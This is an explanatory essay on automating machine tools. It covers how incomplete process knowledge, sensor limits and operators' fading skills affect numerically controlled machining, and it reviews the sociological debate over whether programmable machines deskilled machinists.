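Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, describes understanding of a manufacturing process as a graph of causes and effects. Each point on the graph is a variable, such as the spindle speed, the hardness of the metal or the diameter of the finished part. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects. The real process has a complete graph, but people only ever know a partial copy, with some variables and arrows missing.

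Bohn then plots each step of a process by how much people know about it (horizontal) and how far a fixed procedure determines what happens in it (vertical). The vertical scale runs from somebody deciding everything from moment to moment, at the bottom, to written or programmed instructions controlling every action, at the top. Steps near the diagonal work reasonably well. Below it, people know enough to use a stricter procedure, which would probably give cheaper and more consistent results. Above it, the procedure is stricter than their knowledge can support, and the step works badly.

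### A shaft with one cause missing

Suppose an engineer wants a lathe to make the 46 mm steel shaft without an operator. The diameter has to lie between 45.95 and 46.05 mm. As far as she knows, it depends on two things:

tool position → diameter ← tool wear

One afternoon she measures a long run of shafts and finds that wear adds 0.01 mm to the diameter every ten shafts. She writes a rule that moves the tool 0.005 mm towards the centre of the bar after every ten shafts. For the rest of the day, the lathe produces shafts very close to 46.00 mm in diameter.

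A fixed rule that corrects for tool wear does not correct for the lathe warming up. Suppose an operator starts with a cold lathe, measures the first shaft, sets the tool to give exactly 46.00 mm and leaves. Over the next two hours, the casting that carries the spindle warms and expands, which moves the bar 0.03 mm closer to the tool and takes 0.06 mm off the diameter. At one shaft a minute, each shaft is 0.0005 mm smaller than the last, so the 100th is at the lower limit of 45.95 mm and the ones after it are scrap, even though the rule has corrected for wear perfectly.

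The graph left out a third cause, the machine's temperature. Many machinists would have known about it. One who worked on a flexible manufacturing system told Scott that "things drift on a daily basis", and mentioned the outside temperature and how long the machine had been running.

Bohn grades knowledge of a variable from stage 0 to stage 5. The engineer's knowledge of temperature was at stage 0 because she did not know that it mattered, so its effects would have looked like random error. At stage 1 somebody notices that cold mornings cause trouble. At stage 2 they can measure the temperature, at stage 3 change its average level, and at stage 4 hold it steady. Stage 5 is perfect control under all conditions, which people can approach but never reach.

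She could run the lathe for two hours before cutting, or buy one whose casting expands without moving the bar. She could also have a gauge measure every shaft and the control move the tool to correct any error. This feedback works even if nobody has thought of temperature, but it can be no more accurate than the measurement. A steel shaft still at 40 °C measures about 0.011 mm more than it will at 20 °C, so a control that relies on the reading will make every shaft about 0.011 mm too small.

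Bohn places the first numerically controlled machines above the diagonal because they followed a stricter procedure than conventional machinists did, based on less knowledge. Conventional machinists adjusted the cut as it ran, using knowledge that the programmers lacked or could not put into a program. The new machines therefore suffered frequent disruptions.

Programmers could not make the machine detect chatter, so they often chose slower speeds at which it was unlikely to occur. If the shaft might chatter at 955 revolutions per minute, a cautious programmer might choose 700, and the cut would take 43 seconds instead of 31. People who know more precisely when chatter starts need a smaller safety margin. Later, engineers used the mathematics of vibration to redesign machine frames so that the machines could run faster without chatter.

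### Metal, tools and machines vary

Taylor's cutting tests identified twelve groups of variables that affect the best cutting speed. By his estimates, which Bohn reproduces, the quality of the metal, such as its hardness, could change that speed by a factor of 100, the tool material by a factor of 7, the shape of the cutting edge by a factor of 6 and a coolant by a factor of only 1.4. A rule that begins "IF the bar is steel AND the tool is carbide" coarsely covers two of the twelve groups and omits the rest.

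Many shops deal with tool wear by giving each tool a fixed life, a method Scott found in British flexible manufacturing systems. Someone sets a cutting time for each tool, usually from past experience, and the central computer calls for a replacement when the tool has used a set percentage of it. The decision is based only on cutting time, not on the tool's condition. Suppose the average edge lasts 51 minutes and the shop changes every edge after 35. An edge that could have lasted 80 minutes is thrown away less than half used, while one that chips after 20 minutes goes on cutting bad parts for another 15.

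Scott also draws on a distinction between static and dynamic errors. A static error is the same every time, like the sag in a machine's bed, and a programmer can correct it by building an equal and opposite error into the program. Dynamic errors come and go unpredictably. They are harder to trace in a flexible manufacturing system than on a single machine, because the fault could lie in the tool, the spindle, the fixture, the pallet that carries the part, or a poor fit between any of these.

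If a hole is out of position in a system with four machines, 12 pallets and two copies of the drill at each machine, any of 96 combinations of machine, pallet and drill could have produced it. Managers at one plant that Scott visited gave up some of the flexibility they had paid for so they could find their mistakes. They decided to run each job on only two machines if possible, and to use no more than eight of the 12 pallets at once. With two drills per machine, that would leave 32 combinations.

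### Sensors register less than an operator does

A machine could respond to variation if it could detect it. Tönshoff, Wulfsberg and colleagues surveyed attempts to do this up to 1988 in *Developments and Trends in Monitoring and Control of Machining Processes*. A monitoring system needs a sensor, a way to clean up the signal, a model that relates the signal to something of interest, such as wear, and a strategy for responding. They thought the models were often the weak part. In many cases the sensor's measurements had little correlation with what the engineer wanted to know.

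One experiment in their survey, by Inasaki in Yokohama, used a sensor on the shank of a lathe tool to pick up acoustic emission, the high-frequency vibration that metal gives off as it deforms and breaks. The signal jumped when a small piece chipped off the cutting edge, but fell when a large piece broke off, because the tool was then cutting less deeply. A rule that raised the alarm only when the signal rose would miss the serious damage, so Inasaki's system had to detect sudden steps in either direction.

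Sensor placement also matters. At any one frequency, the vibration a sensor picks up is the force multiplied by the machine's mobility, meaning how readily it moves at that frequency. Suppose a force of 100 newtons acts at a frequency where the mobility is 0.01 mm/s per newton, and a force of 10 newtons acts where it is 0.2 mm/s per newton. The large force produces a vibration of 1 mm/s and the small one 2 mm/s, so the less important force looks twice as important. Researchers in the survey got round this by also putting a force sensor directly under the cutting edge.

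Operators do not have to identify a sound by its frequency, and they can check it against what they see. Bohn points out that a computer that must pick chatter out of the noise of cutting also needs a sensor that can survive coolant, dirt and flying chips. Machine builders took years to add reliable detection of chatter and broken tools.

After detecting a broken tool, an operator stops the machine, checks the part for damage, changes the tool and decides whether to carry on. A programmed machine needs a rule for each of these steps as well as for detecting the break. Scott found that the diagnostic codes on machine screens could mislead operators, for instance by indicating that a tool conveyor was out of position when the actual fault was a loss of power.

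### How adaptive control works, and where it is weak

The adaptive control on the Haas lathe lowers the feed when the load on the tool passes a limit. Tönshoff and colleagues distinguish three levels of adaptive control. The simplest stops the feed or the whole machine when a reading passes a threshold. Adaptive control with constraints removes metal as fast as it can without exceeding set limits on force, torque, power or temperature. Adaptive control with optimisation adjusts the cut to reach a goal, such as the lowest cost per part, so it needs a model of how speed and feed affect cost.

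Someone has to set the thresholds for fixed rules unless the system can set its own, as one company's did. That system had successfully supervised a high-volume drilling operation since 1984. The tool cut a large diameter, a small diameter and a flat face in turn, so the normal force level changed during every part. In a teach-in cycle, the system recorded the force along the whole path while the tool machined a sample part, and then calculated an upper limit for each zone.

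Suppose the normal forces are 1,200, 800 and 2,000 newtons, and the limits are 30 percent higher, at 1,560, 1,040 and 2,600. A single limit for the whole path would have to be 2,600, or the machine would stop on every good part. The force on the small diameter could then rise to more than three times its normal value without an alarm. Separate limits solve this, but each new part needs its own teach-in cycle, which is a small share of the work in a run of 100,000 parts but a large share in a run of five.

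Scott's fieldwork showed that adaptive control worked least well on small tools, which are the ones that break most readily. A likely reason is that small tools use very little power. A drill cuts a strip of metal half its own diameter wide along each radius, at an average speed of half the speed at its rim, so the power in kilowatts is

P = v × D × f × k / 240,000

where v is the speed at the rim in metres per minute, D the diameter in millimetres, f the feed per revolution in millimetres and k the metal's resistance in newtons per square millimetre. With k at 2,000 and v at 25, a 20 mm drill with a feed of 0.3 mm needs 1.25 kW. A 2 mm drill with a feed of 0.04 mm needs about 17 watts.

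If wear raises the power by half, the large drill draws an extra 625 watts, which is easy to detect, but the small one draws only 8 more. The power needed to turn the spindle alone can easily vary by more than that as the bearings warm up. A threshold low enough to protect the small drill would keep stopping the machine unnecessarily, and a higher one would let the drill break. The small drill also turns at about 4,000 revolutions per minute, so it can snap before the motor's power reading has changed much. A machinist feeding it by hand can feel it start to bind.

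Even where adaptive control works, it may bring little benefit. In lecture slides at MIT, Whitney (2004) calls it "a misplaced effort". It lets a shop cut faster, because the programmer no longer has to allow for a random hard spot that might break the tool. But most machine tools spend most of their time not cutting, so cutting faster only adds to their idle time. If a machine cuts for 10 percent of the year (876 hours), cutting 20 percent faster saves 146 hours, or 1.7 percent of the year.

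Whitney's objection applies to using sensors to speed up a cut, but much less to using them to let a machine run unattended. Tönshoff and colleagues describe a case where monitoring raised a machine's effective cutting time from 10 to 65 percent, largely by letting it run at weekends and on holidays.

### Rules go out of date

Taylor's own most famous discovery overturned an accepted rule. Toolmakers believed, as he did, that overheating a steel tool during hardening ruined it. When a demonstration went wrong, he blamed the workers who had heated the tools, and set out to measure how much damage each temperature did. Tools got worse at about 930 °C, as he expected, but above about 940 °C they began to improve and continued to do so almost to their melting point. The result was high-speed steel, which could cut at about 30 metres per minute, nearly four times as fast as the best earlier tools.

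A shop that kept its old speeds after buying the new tools would have wasted about three-quarters of its cutting time, but nothing would have shown this because the parts would still have been good. Out-of-date rules are often hard to notice for this reason.

Fixed rules sometimes fail dangerously by missing a real fault. Carbide inserts, the replaceable cutting edges on a milling cutter, produce a sudden pulse of force when they break, and engineers built detectors for that pulse. Ceramic inserts can break without it, so a shop that switched from carbide to ceramic and kept its old detector could have missed breakages. Tönshoff and colleagues describe a new detector that used three sensors to pick up the periodic change in cutting force caused by a missing edge.

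The US National Research Council's *The Competitive Edge* (1991) concluded that many factory installations of sensors had failed because conditions had changed from those for which engineers had tuned the system, although the sensors were good enough. It noted that adaptive control responds to changes in the surroundings but relies on a fixed model of the process, and proposed systems that would revise their models from experience.

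A new process can make most of the old rules irrelevant at once. Electrical discharge machining removes metal with sparks instead of a cutting edge. The metal's hardness, the most important variable on Taylor's list, has no effect on this process, but its melting point and electrical conductivity matter a great deal. Bohn describes another new process, electrochemical machining, which dissolves the metal. When he wrote, engineers still had to find the right tool shape by trial and error. Moving to a new process therefore takes a shop back towards the left of Bohn's plot, and a strict procedure that suited the old process may be much too strict for the new one.

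### Operators lose the practice they need

When the rules fail, an operator has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to make operators worse at taking over. Her examples came mainly from process plants, such as chemical works, and from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones.

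Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often.

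Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so.

Watching for rare faults is a poor substitute for practice. Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

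Automatic control can also hide a fault as it develops. Suppose the edge on the lathe wears until the metal's effective resistance to cutting rises from 2,000 to 3,000 newtons per square millimetre. If power is limited to 2.4 kW, the reading rises to that limit and stays there because the control keeps lowering the feed. When the resistance reaches 3,000, the feed has dropped from 0.20 to 0.16 mm and the cut takes 39 seconds instead of 31. An operator who watches only the power sees a steady reading until the edge fails. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements, like the falling feed, and that they fail obviously.

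Her most worrying point was that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators in the control room, and their successors could not be expected to have those skills. One of Scott's machinists, discussing flexible manufacturing systems, similarly doubted that anybody could recognise a tool that was cutting badly without the experience of "standing right next to it when it's cutting".

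Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to machine tools than to aircraft. Most machining faults allow the machine to stop, so people have time to think and do not have to take manual control suddenly. But they still have to work out what went wrong, a skill that Scott's machinist thought they would lack. Bainbridge recommended practice on a simulator and, where possible, a short period of manual control in every shift. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

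### A feeling for machines and materials

In the 1980s two Munich sociologists, Böhle and Milkau, studied what operators of computer-controlled machines still needed to know. For *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge*, they interviewed engineers, manufacturing managers, foremen and workers in the West German machine-building industry, where many firms are small or medium-sized and employ skilled workers.

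Firms repeatedly said that programs had to be adjusted to actual conditions. The owner of one company said that as long as people worked with metal, it was "impossible to plan everything". Computer control had relieved his workers of physical effort, but he still needed their skill.

Part of that skill was what Böhle and Milkau called a feeling for machines and materials. Workers could judge how a cut was going from the sound of the machine, and could tell how a particular piece of metal would behave. They used sight, hearing and touch together, and let each stage of the work guide the next instead of planning it all in advance. They spoke of getting involved with a machine or knowing it inside out. This feeling was one of the ways workers learned the facts they reasoned about, and Böhle and Milkau insisted that it did not replace rational thought or interfere with it.

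The interviews revealed a contradiction. Firms needed operators who could recognise a breaking tool by its sound, but the new machines and the new organisation of work were taking away the means of learning to do so:

- Enclosures hid the cut and muffled it.
- Higher speeds made it harder to follow.
- Workers moved between machines, so they no longer had one that they knew well.
- They had to plan further ahead, and could make few or no adjustments during the cut.

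Workers reported feeling insecure, overburdened and mentally stressed, and some came into conflict with their superiors. Some broke safety rules by taking the covers off their machines to see the cut better.

This evidence is mostly what people said about their work. Böhle and Milkau do not say how many workers removed covers, and did not compare how many faults operators caught with the covers on and off. Skilled workers and the managers who employed them may have had reasons to stress the value of skill. But workers who removed covers risked injury and trouble with a foreman, so they presumably found the view useful.

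Bohn's scheme also suggests that a firm may stay above the diagonal for longer if its operators can no longer notice odd sounds and cold-morning errors, because such observations are one of the main ways a firm discovers variables missing from its graph. Böhle and Milkau wanted firms to take these skills into account when designing controls, organising work and training people, and some engineers were already trying to design machines this way.

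### Two centuries at Beretta

Many of these failures came from a lack of knowledge, which people can acquire. The best evidence is the history of Beretta, an Italian gunmaker owned by the same family since it started in 1492. Its basic product has changed so little that changes in manufacturing stand out. Jaikumar's *From Filing and Fitting to Flexible Manufacturing* (2005) describes six transformations in how people controlled the process. Bohn's companion paper reproduces its figures.

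| System | Adopted at Beretta | Main instrument of control | Share of work spent on rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| English system of machine tools | 1810 | Micrometer | 80% |
| American system of interchangeable parts | 1860 | Go/no-go gauge | 50% |
| Taylor's scientific management | 1928 | Stopwatch | 25% |
| Statistical process control | 1950 | Control chart | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1976 | Electronic gauge | 2% |
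| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 1987 | Computer workstation | 0.5% |

Before 1800, a master judged by eye and with calipers whether a part matched the shop's model. The micrometer let workers measure a part against a drawing. A go/no-go gauge has two openings, and a good part fits one but not the other. A control chart plots measurements over time, with lines that mark the normal range of variation, so workers can tell a real change from chance variation.

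A control chart would have helped with the shafts on Monday morning. Suppose individual shafts normally vary around 46.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. The control lines usually go three standard deviations either side of the mean, which here is 45.985 and 46.015 mm. The average shaft would reach the lower line after about 30 shafts, roughly 70 before it reached the limit on the drawing. The chart would not show that temperature was the cause, but it would give somebody a reason to look for one.

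Beretta adopted statistical control when it won a contract to make the American Garand rifle, which needed much tighter tolerances than its earlier guns. Even so, rejects on the frame line fell from 15 to 3 percent. Bohn regards such changes as evidence that knowledge grew along with procedure.

The history supports the optimists, with some reservations. It covers one successful firm with an unusually stable product, and better machines and materials must have caused some of the improvement. Beretta also adopted numerical control well over a decade after the first users, so it may have avoided the worst early failures because others had already learned from them. Even the last type of plant still needed people. The smallest efficient one had 30 machines and 30 people, with 10 on the line and 20 in staff jobs such as engineering.

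Bohn thought fixed procedures could almost completely control a mature process that makes a familiar product. Rare events would remain, though, and the sensible rule for an emergency is to stop the machine and call for help. New products and materials also keep bringing new variables. He cites a study that scored 62 improvement projects in wire-making on how far they developed a theory of the problem and how far they tested changes in the factory. Only projects that did a lot of both improved performance. This kind of knowledge depends on people who understand the theory and can see what happens on the shop floor.

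### Running without an operator

Bohn describes how measurement typically moves from a laboratory to a test room at the factory, and then to a bench beside the machines. Later, machine builders fit the instrument to the machine, at first to measure with the cut stopped and eventually during cutting. Each move lets somebody, or the control itself, correct errors sooner.

In 1988 machining was still at an early stage of this development. Tönshoff and colleagues reported that firms usually restricted unattended shifts to simple, repetitive work with loose tolerances. On these shifts, firms cut cast iron but not steel, because long steel chips could jam the machine.

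By 2026, those limits no longer generally apply. Shops run lathes and milling machines overnight on steel and harder alloys, with robots or bar feeders to load them. High-pressure coolant and cutting edges that break up chips have made jams less likely. Probes measure the part inside the machine, a laser or touch sensor checks for a broken drill between cuts, and the control switches to a spare when a tool reaches its limit. Some machines detect chatter with a microphone or vibration sensor and change the spindle speed to stop it.

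Shops still usually test a job with a person present before they leave it to run alone. This suits long runs and repeat orders better than a single part in an unfamiliar metal. When a fault occurs at night, the machine also often stops, as Bohn recommended for emergencies. If a drill breaks two hours into an eight-hour run and the machine has no spare, it stops and sends a message. The shop loses up to six hours of cutting but keeps the part, and somebody works out in the morning why the drill broke.

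## Do programmable machines take skill away from workers?

When a lathe stops in the night with a broken drill, a machinist, a programmer or an engineer may work out the cause in the morning. Since the 1970s sociologists and historians have argued about which of them tends to do this. Some think managers chose programmable machines partly so they would no longer have to rely on machinists.

### Planning and doing

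The debate began with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith. As Scott summarises the argument, a craftsman once knew how to make a whole product and decided how to do each step. Taylor, who devised the tool-life equation, wanted managers to collect this knowledge and give workers detailed instructions. Once managers had reduced a job to a routine, engineers could fairly easily build a machine to do it. Sociologists call this deskilling, the loss of skill or discretion from a job when its planning moves to managers, engineers or machines.

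Braverman thought that managers gained in two ways. The first was cheaper labour. Suppose four machinists earn $8 an hour each, or $32 together, and spend a quarter of their time planning. One planner at $10 and three operators at $5 could do the same work for $25 an hour. The second was control, because workers cannot easily prolong a job when managers have worked out how to do it and how long it should take.

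Braverman's evidence about machinery was weaker. He relied on a 1958 study by James Bright, who ranked machines on a scale of 17 levels of automation and concluded that firms overestimated the skill that automated machines required. Scott objects that Braverman also took much of his evidence from equipment sellers and management consultants, and made little effort to find out what happened after firms installed the machines. Sellers have an obvious reason to tell buyers that cheap labour can run their machines.

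National statistics do not settle the question. In American census figures, craftsmen and foremen made up 11 percent of the workforce in 1900, 14 percent in 1970 and roughly 12 percent in 2000. This might mean that skill survived, or only that the job titles did. Braverman warned against judging skill by such categories, which ignored how much farmers and farm labourers knew. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised the theory, evidence and methods behind the deskilling thesis. Much of the dispute came to depend on studies of particular trades, often machining.

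### Recording a machinist or calculating a path

Record-playback is one of two ways to automate a machine tool that the historian David Noble described in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979). Engineers at General Electric, the machine-tool builder Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed it in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat those movements and produce a copy.

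The tape for the steel shaft would store the approach to the bar, the 100 mm cut and the withdrawal. If the machinist eased the feed halfway along because he heard chatter, the tape would store that too, without anyone having to ask him why or write a rule. Record-playback avoided the problem that later held up knowledge engineers, because it copied what the machinist did instead of what he could say. But the tape held only one performance, so it would ease the feed at the same place on every bar and could not respond to a bar that chattered somewhere else.

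Numerical control (NC) began with the problem of cutting an outline from a set of points. John Parsons, whose company in Michigan made helicopter rotor blades, received the outline of a part as 17 points, and his staff used punched-card calculating machines to produce 200 points from them. One worker then read the figures aloud from a table while two others cut the outline, each moving the cutting machine along one axis. Parsons saw that the cutting machine could take the numbers directly.

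A calculation shows why he wanted so many points. If a tool moves in straight lines between points a distance L apart on a curve of radius R, the largest gap between the line and the curve is about

L² / (8R)

For an edge 600 mm long with a radius of 500 mm, 17 evenly spaced points are 37.5 mm apart, and the gap between the curve and the straight segments joining them is about 0.35 mm. With 200 points, the spacing is about 3 mm and the gap is about 0.002 mm. These gaps can be calculated even if nobody has made such a part before.

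In 1949 Parsons sold the idea to the US Air Force and brought in the MIT engineers who built the 1952 milling machine. They described the part mathematically, then the path of the tool, and then broke the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Few of them had worked with machine tools. According to Noble, they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill easily but soon found they could not.

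### Why numerical control won

Military money was a large part of the reason. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on NC between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 NC machines in aircraft factories and for the firms to learn to use them. Other builders quickly joined in.

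The Air Force also promoted a programming language called APT, which could direct a tool along five axes but needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training. Many firms had to adopt it to get military work. Small firms, which made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971, could rarely afford it.

Noble accepts that record-playback could not have made the Air Force's most complex parts, and that numerical control (NC) promised larger savings on templates and special clamps. An NC program is also easier to revise than a recording. If a designer moves a hole by 2 mm, an NC programmer changes a figure or two, while record-playback requires a machinist to make and record a new first part.

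For simpler work, though, Noble thought record-playback was at least as reliable as NC. Both could hold a tolerance of a thousandth of an inch (0.025 mm), and with record-playback the machinist could correct mistakes while recording. He concluded that large firms also disliked it because it left control with machinists. GE's machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946, and its automation project started soon afterwards. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that NC gave management firm control of the process, which he thought was right.

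These remarks are good evidence of what some people at GE thought, but Noble collected much of his evidence from interviews and letters decades later. The Air Force's reasons are harder to check. Noble mentions in his later book *Forces of Production* (reissued 2011) that vital Air Force records no longer existed when he began.

Other writers doubted that control mattered so much. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that Noble's explanation did not fit the tool and die industry, whose craftsmen make the tools and moulds that other factories use. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, a left-wing article, gave higher productivity, and therefore higher profits, as the main reason for new technology. Noble thought profit was an incomplete explanation, partly because firms rarely checked afterwards whether a new machine had paid for itself.

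Noble's argument is stronger for small shops, which did not need five axes and were never able to buy record-playback. Gisholt had designed its system for machinists on the shop floor, but dropped it after Giddings and Lewis bought the company. However, a firm selling numerical controls might have dropped a rival product without considering machinists.

Scott gives a practical reason why office staff wrote the early programs. Computers were primitive, a complicated part took a long time to program, and managers did not want an expensive machine to stand idle while its operator did the programming. The large firms that first bought NC already had specialist departments to do it. Smaller firms later copied the arrangement for simpler parts, so the division of labour continued after the technical reasons for it had gone.

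### The seventy percent dial

NC gave managers less control than many had hoped. Some expected to read the time for each job off the tape, which would be 31 seconds for the cut on the shaft. But operators could still change the feed with the override dial, which Noble often found set uniformly at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed feed. At 70 percent, the cut takes 45 seconds. Some managers responded by programming the feed at 130 percent of the proper value, so that the cut would take about 35 seconds with the dial at 70 percent.

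Other managers locked the dials and then had trouble getting good parts, because operators also needed the override to adjust for worn tools and rough castings. A manager who saw a dial at 70 percent could not easily tell whether the operator was protecting a tool or prolonging the job.

Many firms began by putting unskilled people on the new machines. Noble reports that they soon saw their mistake, since the machines could not hold tolerances unaided and collisions were very expensive. Some firms then used their most skilled workers and paid them a premium, but kept the lower job grade in the hope that the machines would eventually need less skill. The official grade in these shops therefore understated what the workers knew.

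### Knowledge that two people can have

Scott's main objection is that Braverman treats knowledge as something that either managers or workers have, but not both. A manager can write down how to do a job without making the worker forget it.

In *Know-how on the job*, Kusterer (1978) studied the working knowledge of people whom employers classed as unskilled. Scott describes how such workers deal with unplanned variation in material, tools or machines, often without anyone noticing. For example, an operator might learn that castings from one supplier sit slightly crooked in the clamp unless someone files off a small ridge first. Kusterer argued that such knowledge gives workers some continuing control over production.

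Tony Manwaring and Stephen Wood (1985) also found tacit skills in semi-skilled work, and doubted that managers could take over all of them. But they thought Kusterer had exaggerated the control these skills gave workers. This seems right, since a firm may depend on the operator who files the ridge and still decide her pay, her hours and the speed of her machine without consulting her.

Shoshana Zuboff argued in 1982 that computers were different, because programmers could turn the judgements in a job into decision rules. Scott responds by separating the content of a process (how the metal changes shape) from its form (how people control it). Electrochemical machining changes the content because it dissolves the metal, so a machinist's knowledge of how cutting tools behave no longer applies. NC changes only the form. A tool still pushes against the metal and wears, thin walls still bend, and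 machinists can still use the same knowledge to explain what went wrong.

This distinction is useful, but it isn't enough to prove Scott's point. If the cutting is the same, the same faults can occur and must be dealt with, but a programmer or a sensor could do that instead of a machinist.

### Fifteen British factories

Scott looked for the skills that survived in flexible manufacturing systems, where no worker stays at a single machine. Between March 1984 and August 1985 he visited 15 plants, each owned by a different company, out of 39 companies he believed had introduced the technology. He usually went twice, and interviewed engineers, managers, operating staff and union representatives. Thirteen of the systems were in production by the time of his last interviews.

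Almost all the plants recruited craft-trained machinists. One of them, Plant H, tried less skilled workers first, and its system ran less efficiently. A machinist at Plant P, which cut difficult metals to tight tolerances, agreed that a semi-skilled person could load the parts, but asked "what's going to happen when something goes wrong, which it does regularly?" A colleague of his described tracing a fault by first putting in the spare tool. If the fault persisted, the cause could still be the program, the machine or the tooling. He could normally rule out the program and would then suspect the tooling, but he needed to know enough about the machine to recognise when the tooling was not the cause.

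Plant D was an exception. It made a limited range of parts with semi-skilled operators, and engineers altered the programs when a design changed. Skilled workers mattered more at plants that kept introducing new products.

Most plants had a separate programming department, and their FMS workers generally had less say over programs than operators of single CNC machines. Two plants gave the programming to the crew, and crews at two small companies also did it because there was no programming department. In one three-person crew, even the worker hired to load parts was learning to set tools and write programs.

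Scott found that managers in several plants explicitly wanted more control over working methods. But they usually treated the division of work as an afterthought to the technical design, which fits poorly with the idea of a deliberate campaign to take skill away from workers.

The study covers a large share of the British systems of its time, but most of them were new, and new systems need more skilled attention than established ones. Scott thought the skills would remain useful afterwards, though he had not yet been able to observe this over many years. The workers were also in a weak position to object, because many of the plants outside aerospace had cut about half their workforce between 1981 and 1985.

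### Needed, held and permitted

Braverman's thesis combines three claims: the work no longer needs the skill, someone other than the worker now holds the skill, and the worker has lost the authority to use it. Each claim can be true without the others. Four cases from Noble and Scott show some of the combinations.

| Plant | Does the work still need a machinist's skill? | Who holds the skill? | Who may change the program? |
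|---|---|---|---|
| GE, Lynn, Massachusetts | Yes | Operators as well as programmers | Programmers and supervisors |
| State arms factory, Kongsberg, Norway | Yes | Operators, who also train in programming | Operators, though a programmer approves the stored version |
| Scott's Plant D | Less than elsewhere, because it makes few kinds of part | Mainly engineers | Engineers |
| Scott's Plant R | Yes | The crew | The crew, until a more traditional management team took over |

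The factories at Lynn and Kongsberg employed about the same number of people, made similar products and used the same types of CNC machine. At Lynn, managers often locked the controls, and a programming fault on the night shift could stop a machine until morning. At Kongsberg, operators changed the order of the cuts or even the whole structure of a program, and one programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". Kongsberg's strong local union had won a say in the new systems, which Noble considered unusual even for Norway.

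Managers did not always admit that the choice of who wrote programs was a question of authority. Noble asked two shop managers in Connecticut why their operators did not write their own programs, most of which were fairly simple. The managers said that operators could not set speeds and feeds or understand the code. Noble pointed out that operators set speeds and feeds on conventional machines and could often be seen reading the tape. One of the managers finally said that they did not want operators to write the programs.

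Bryn Jones, who supervised Scott's research, had already questioned whether capitalist firms must always reduce the skill and autonomy of manual workers. His chapter *Destruction or redistribution of engineering skills* examined this claim for numerical control (NC). According to Scott, Jones observed that fixed cutting times often brought little benefit because the right tools and clamps still did not arrive when operators needed them. Managers then relied on the machinist's initiative to keep production going. Jones (2010), in *Numerical control, work organisation and societal institutions*, also rejected the idea that managers "choose between Fordism, Taylorism and their successors".

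Two other British studies reached compatible results. Burnes (1988), in *New technology and job design*, followed nine engineering companies over three years as they introduced CNC. He concluded that managers' values and competence, and each firm's existing structure, shaped the jobs more than the machines did. Wilson and Buchanan (1988), in *The Effect of New Technology in the Engineering Industry*, found both positive and negative effects on the use of skill in three companies.

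Case studies like these can show that firms use the same machine in different ways, but not how common each way is. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Maryellen Kelley used a survey of American plants to examine how workplaces that let production workers program the machines differed from those that did not. She argued for a "contingency model", in which the effect of programmable machines on skill depends on the circumstances of the workplace. If this is right, industry averages may hide large gains in some shops and large losses in others.

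### How machinists' knowledge changes

Most of this research treats skill as something a worker keeps or loses, but Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, looked at how it changes. They gave 45 people in the American machining industry written tasks that followed the phases of making a part, and interviewed each person for about two hours. Thirty were machinists, of whom ten had never programmed a CNC machine, nine had written five to 25 programs and 11 had written at least 100. The others were eight machine operators and seven engineers, five of whom had never made a part on a machine.

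People with hands-on experience thought about the tasks differently from those with mainly programming experience, and machinists differed from engineers. There was some evidence that learning to program had reorganised how machinists thought. In the researchers' earlier comparison of an expert with a novice, machinists with more CNC experience planned in a more theoretical and step-by-step way, while still concentrating on the technical problems of cutting metal.

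This is evidence that the old knowledge becomes part of the new, at least for people who have both. It is weak evidence about skill in production, because the tasks were on paper. The researchers also designed some of their measures after seeing the answers. Most participants thought the best way to learn was hands-on practice with some classes in the basics. Those who had learned on the job from the beginning were less likely to program, so this older route into the trade may have kept some people out of programming.

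Hungwe (1999), in *Becoming a Machinist in a Changing Industry*, spent 12 weeks observing and interviewing 13 machinists in one shop. Some ran conventional machines, some wrote programs by hand, some programmed from a geometric model on a computer and some operated CNC machines. He found that some knowledge carried over between these jobs, some changed and some did not carry over. The machinists' idea of a good craftsman was also changing, from an independent worker with all-round skill to a member of a team whose members had different skills. They did not all view CNC work the same way. Hungwe describes one CNC operator as reluctant and another as glad to have the job, and a third machinist had gone back to conventional work.

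Other evidence suggests that experienced workers can cope with the change. IPE Search's *New technologies not kicking out older workers* (2019) reports a case study of the metal trades by the German Institute for Employment Research. CNC machines fundamentally changed skilled metalworkers' jobs and required different knowledge, but workers trained on the older machines were not really at a disadvantage compared with younger colleagues.

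### Skills that did disappear

Much of the evidence against Braverman comes from the 1980s, when machines could sense little and workers used a good part of their remaining skill to compensate. Balconi's study of steel, semiconductors and mechanical engineering is the best argument that many older skills did become obsolete, and that firms still needed tacit knowledge, but of a different kind.

A machinist turning a shaft once judged the finish by eye and touch and corrected the diameter by experience. On a newer lathe, a probe measures the diameter and the control moves the tool. Somebody still has to decide whether a drift in the measurements on a Monday morning means a cold machine, a worn tool or a faulty probe. That judgement relies partly on tacit knowledge, because nobody has written a rule for every pattern, but the person who has that knowledge may be a technician who has never turned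 a shaft by hand.

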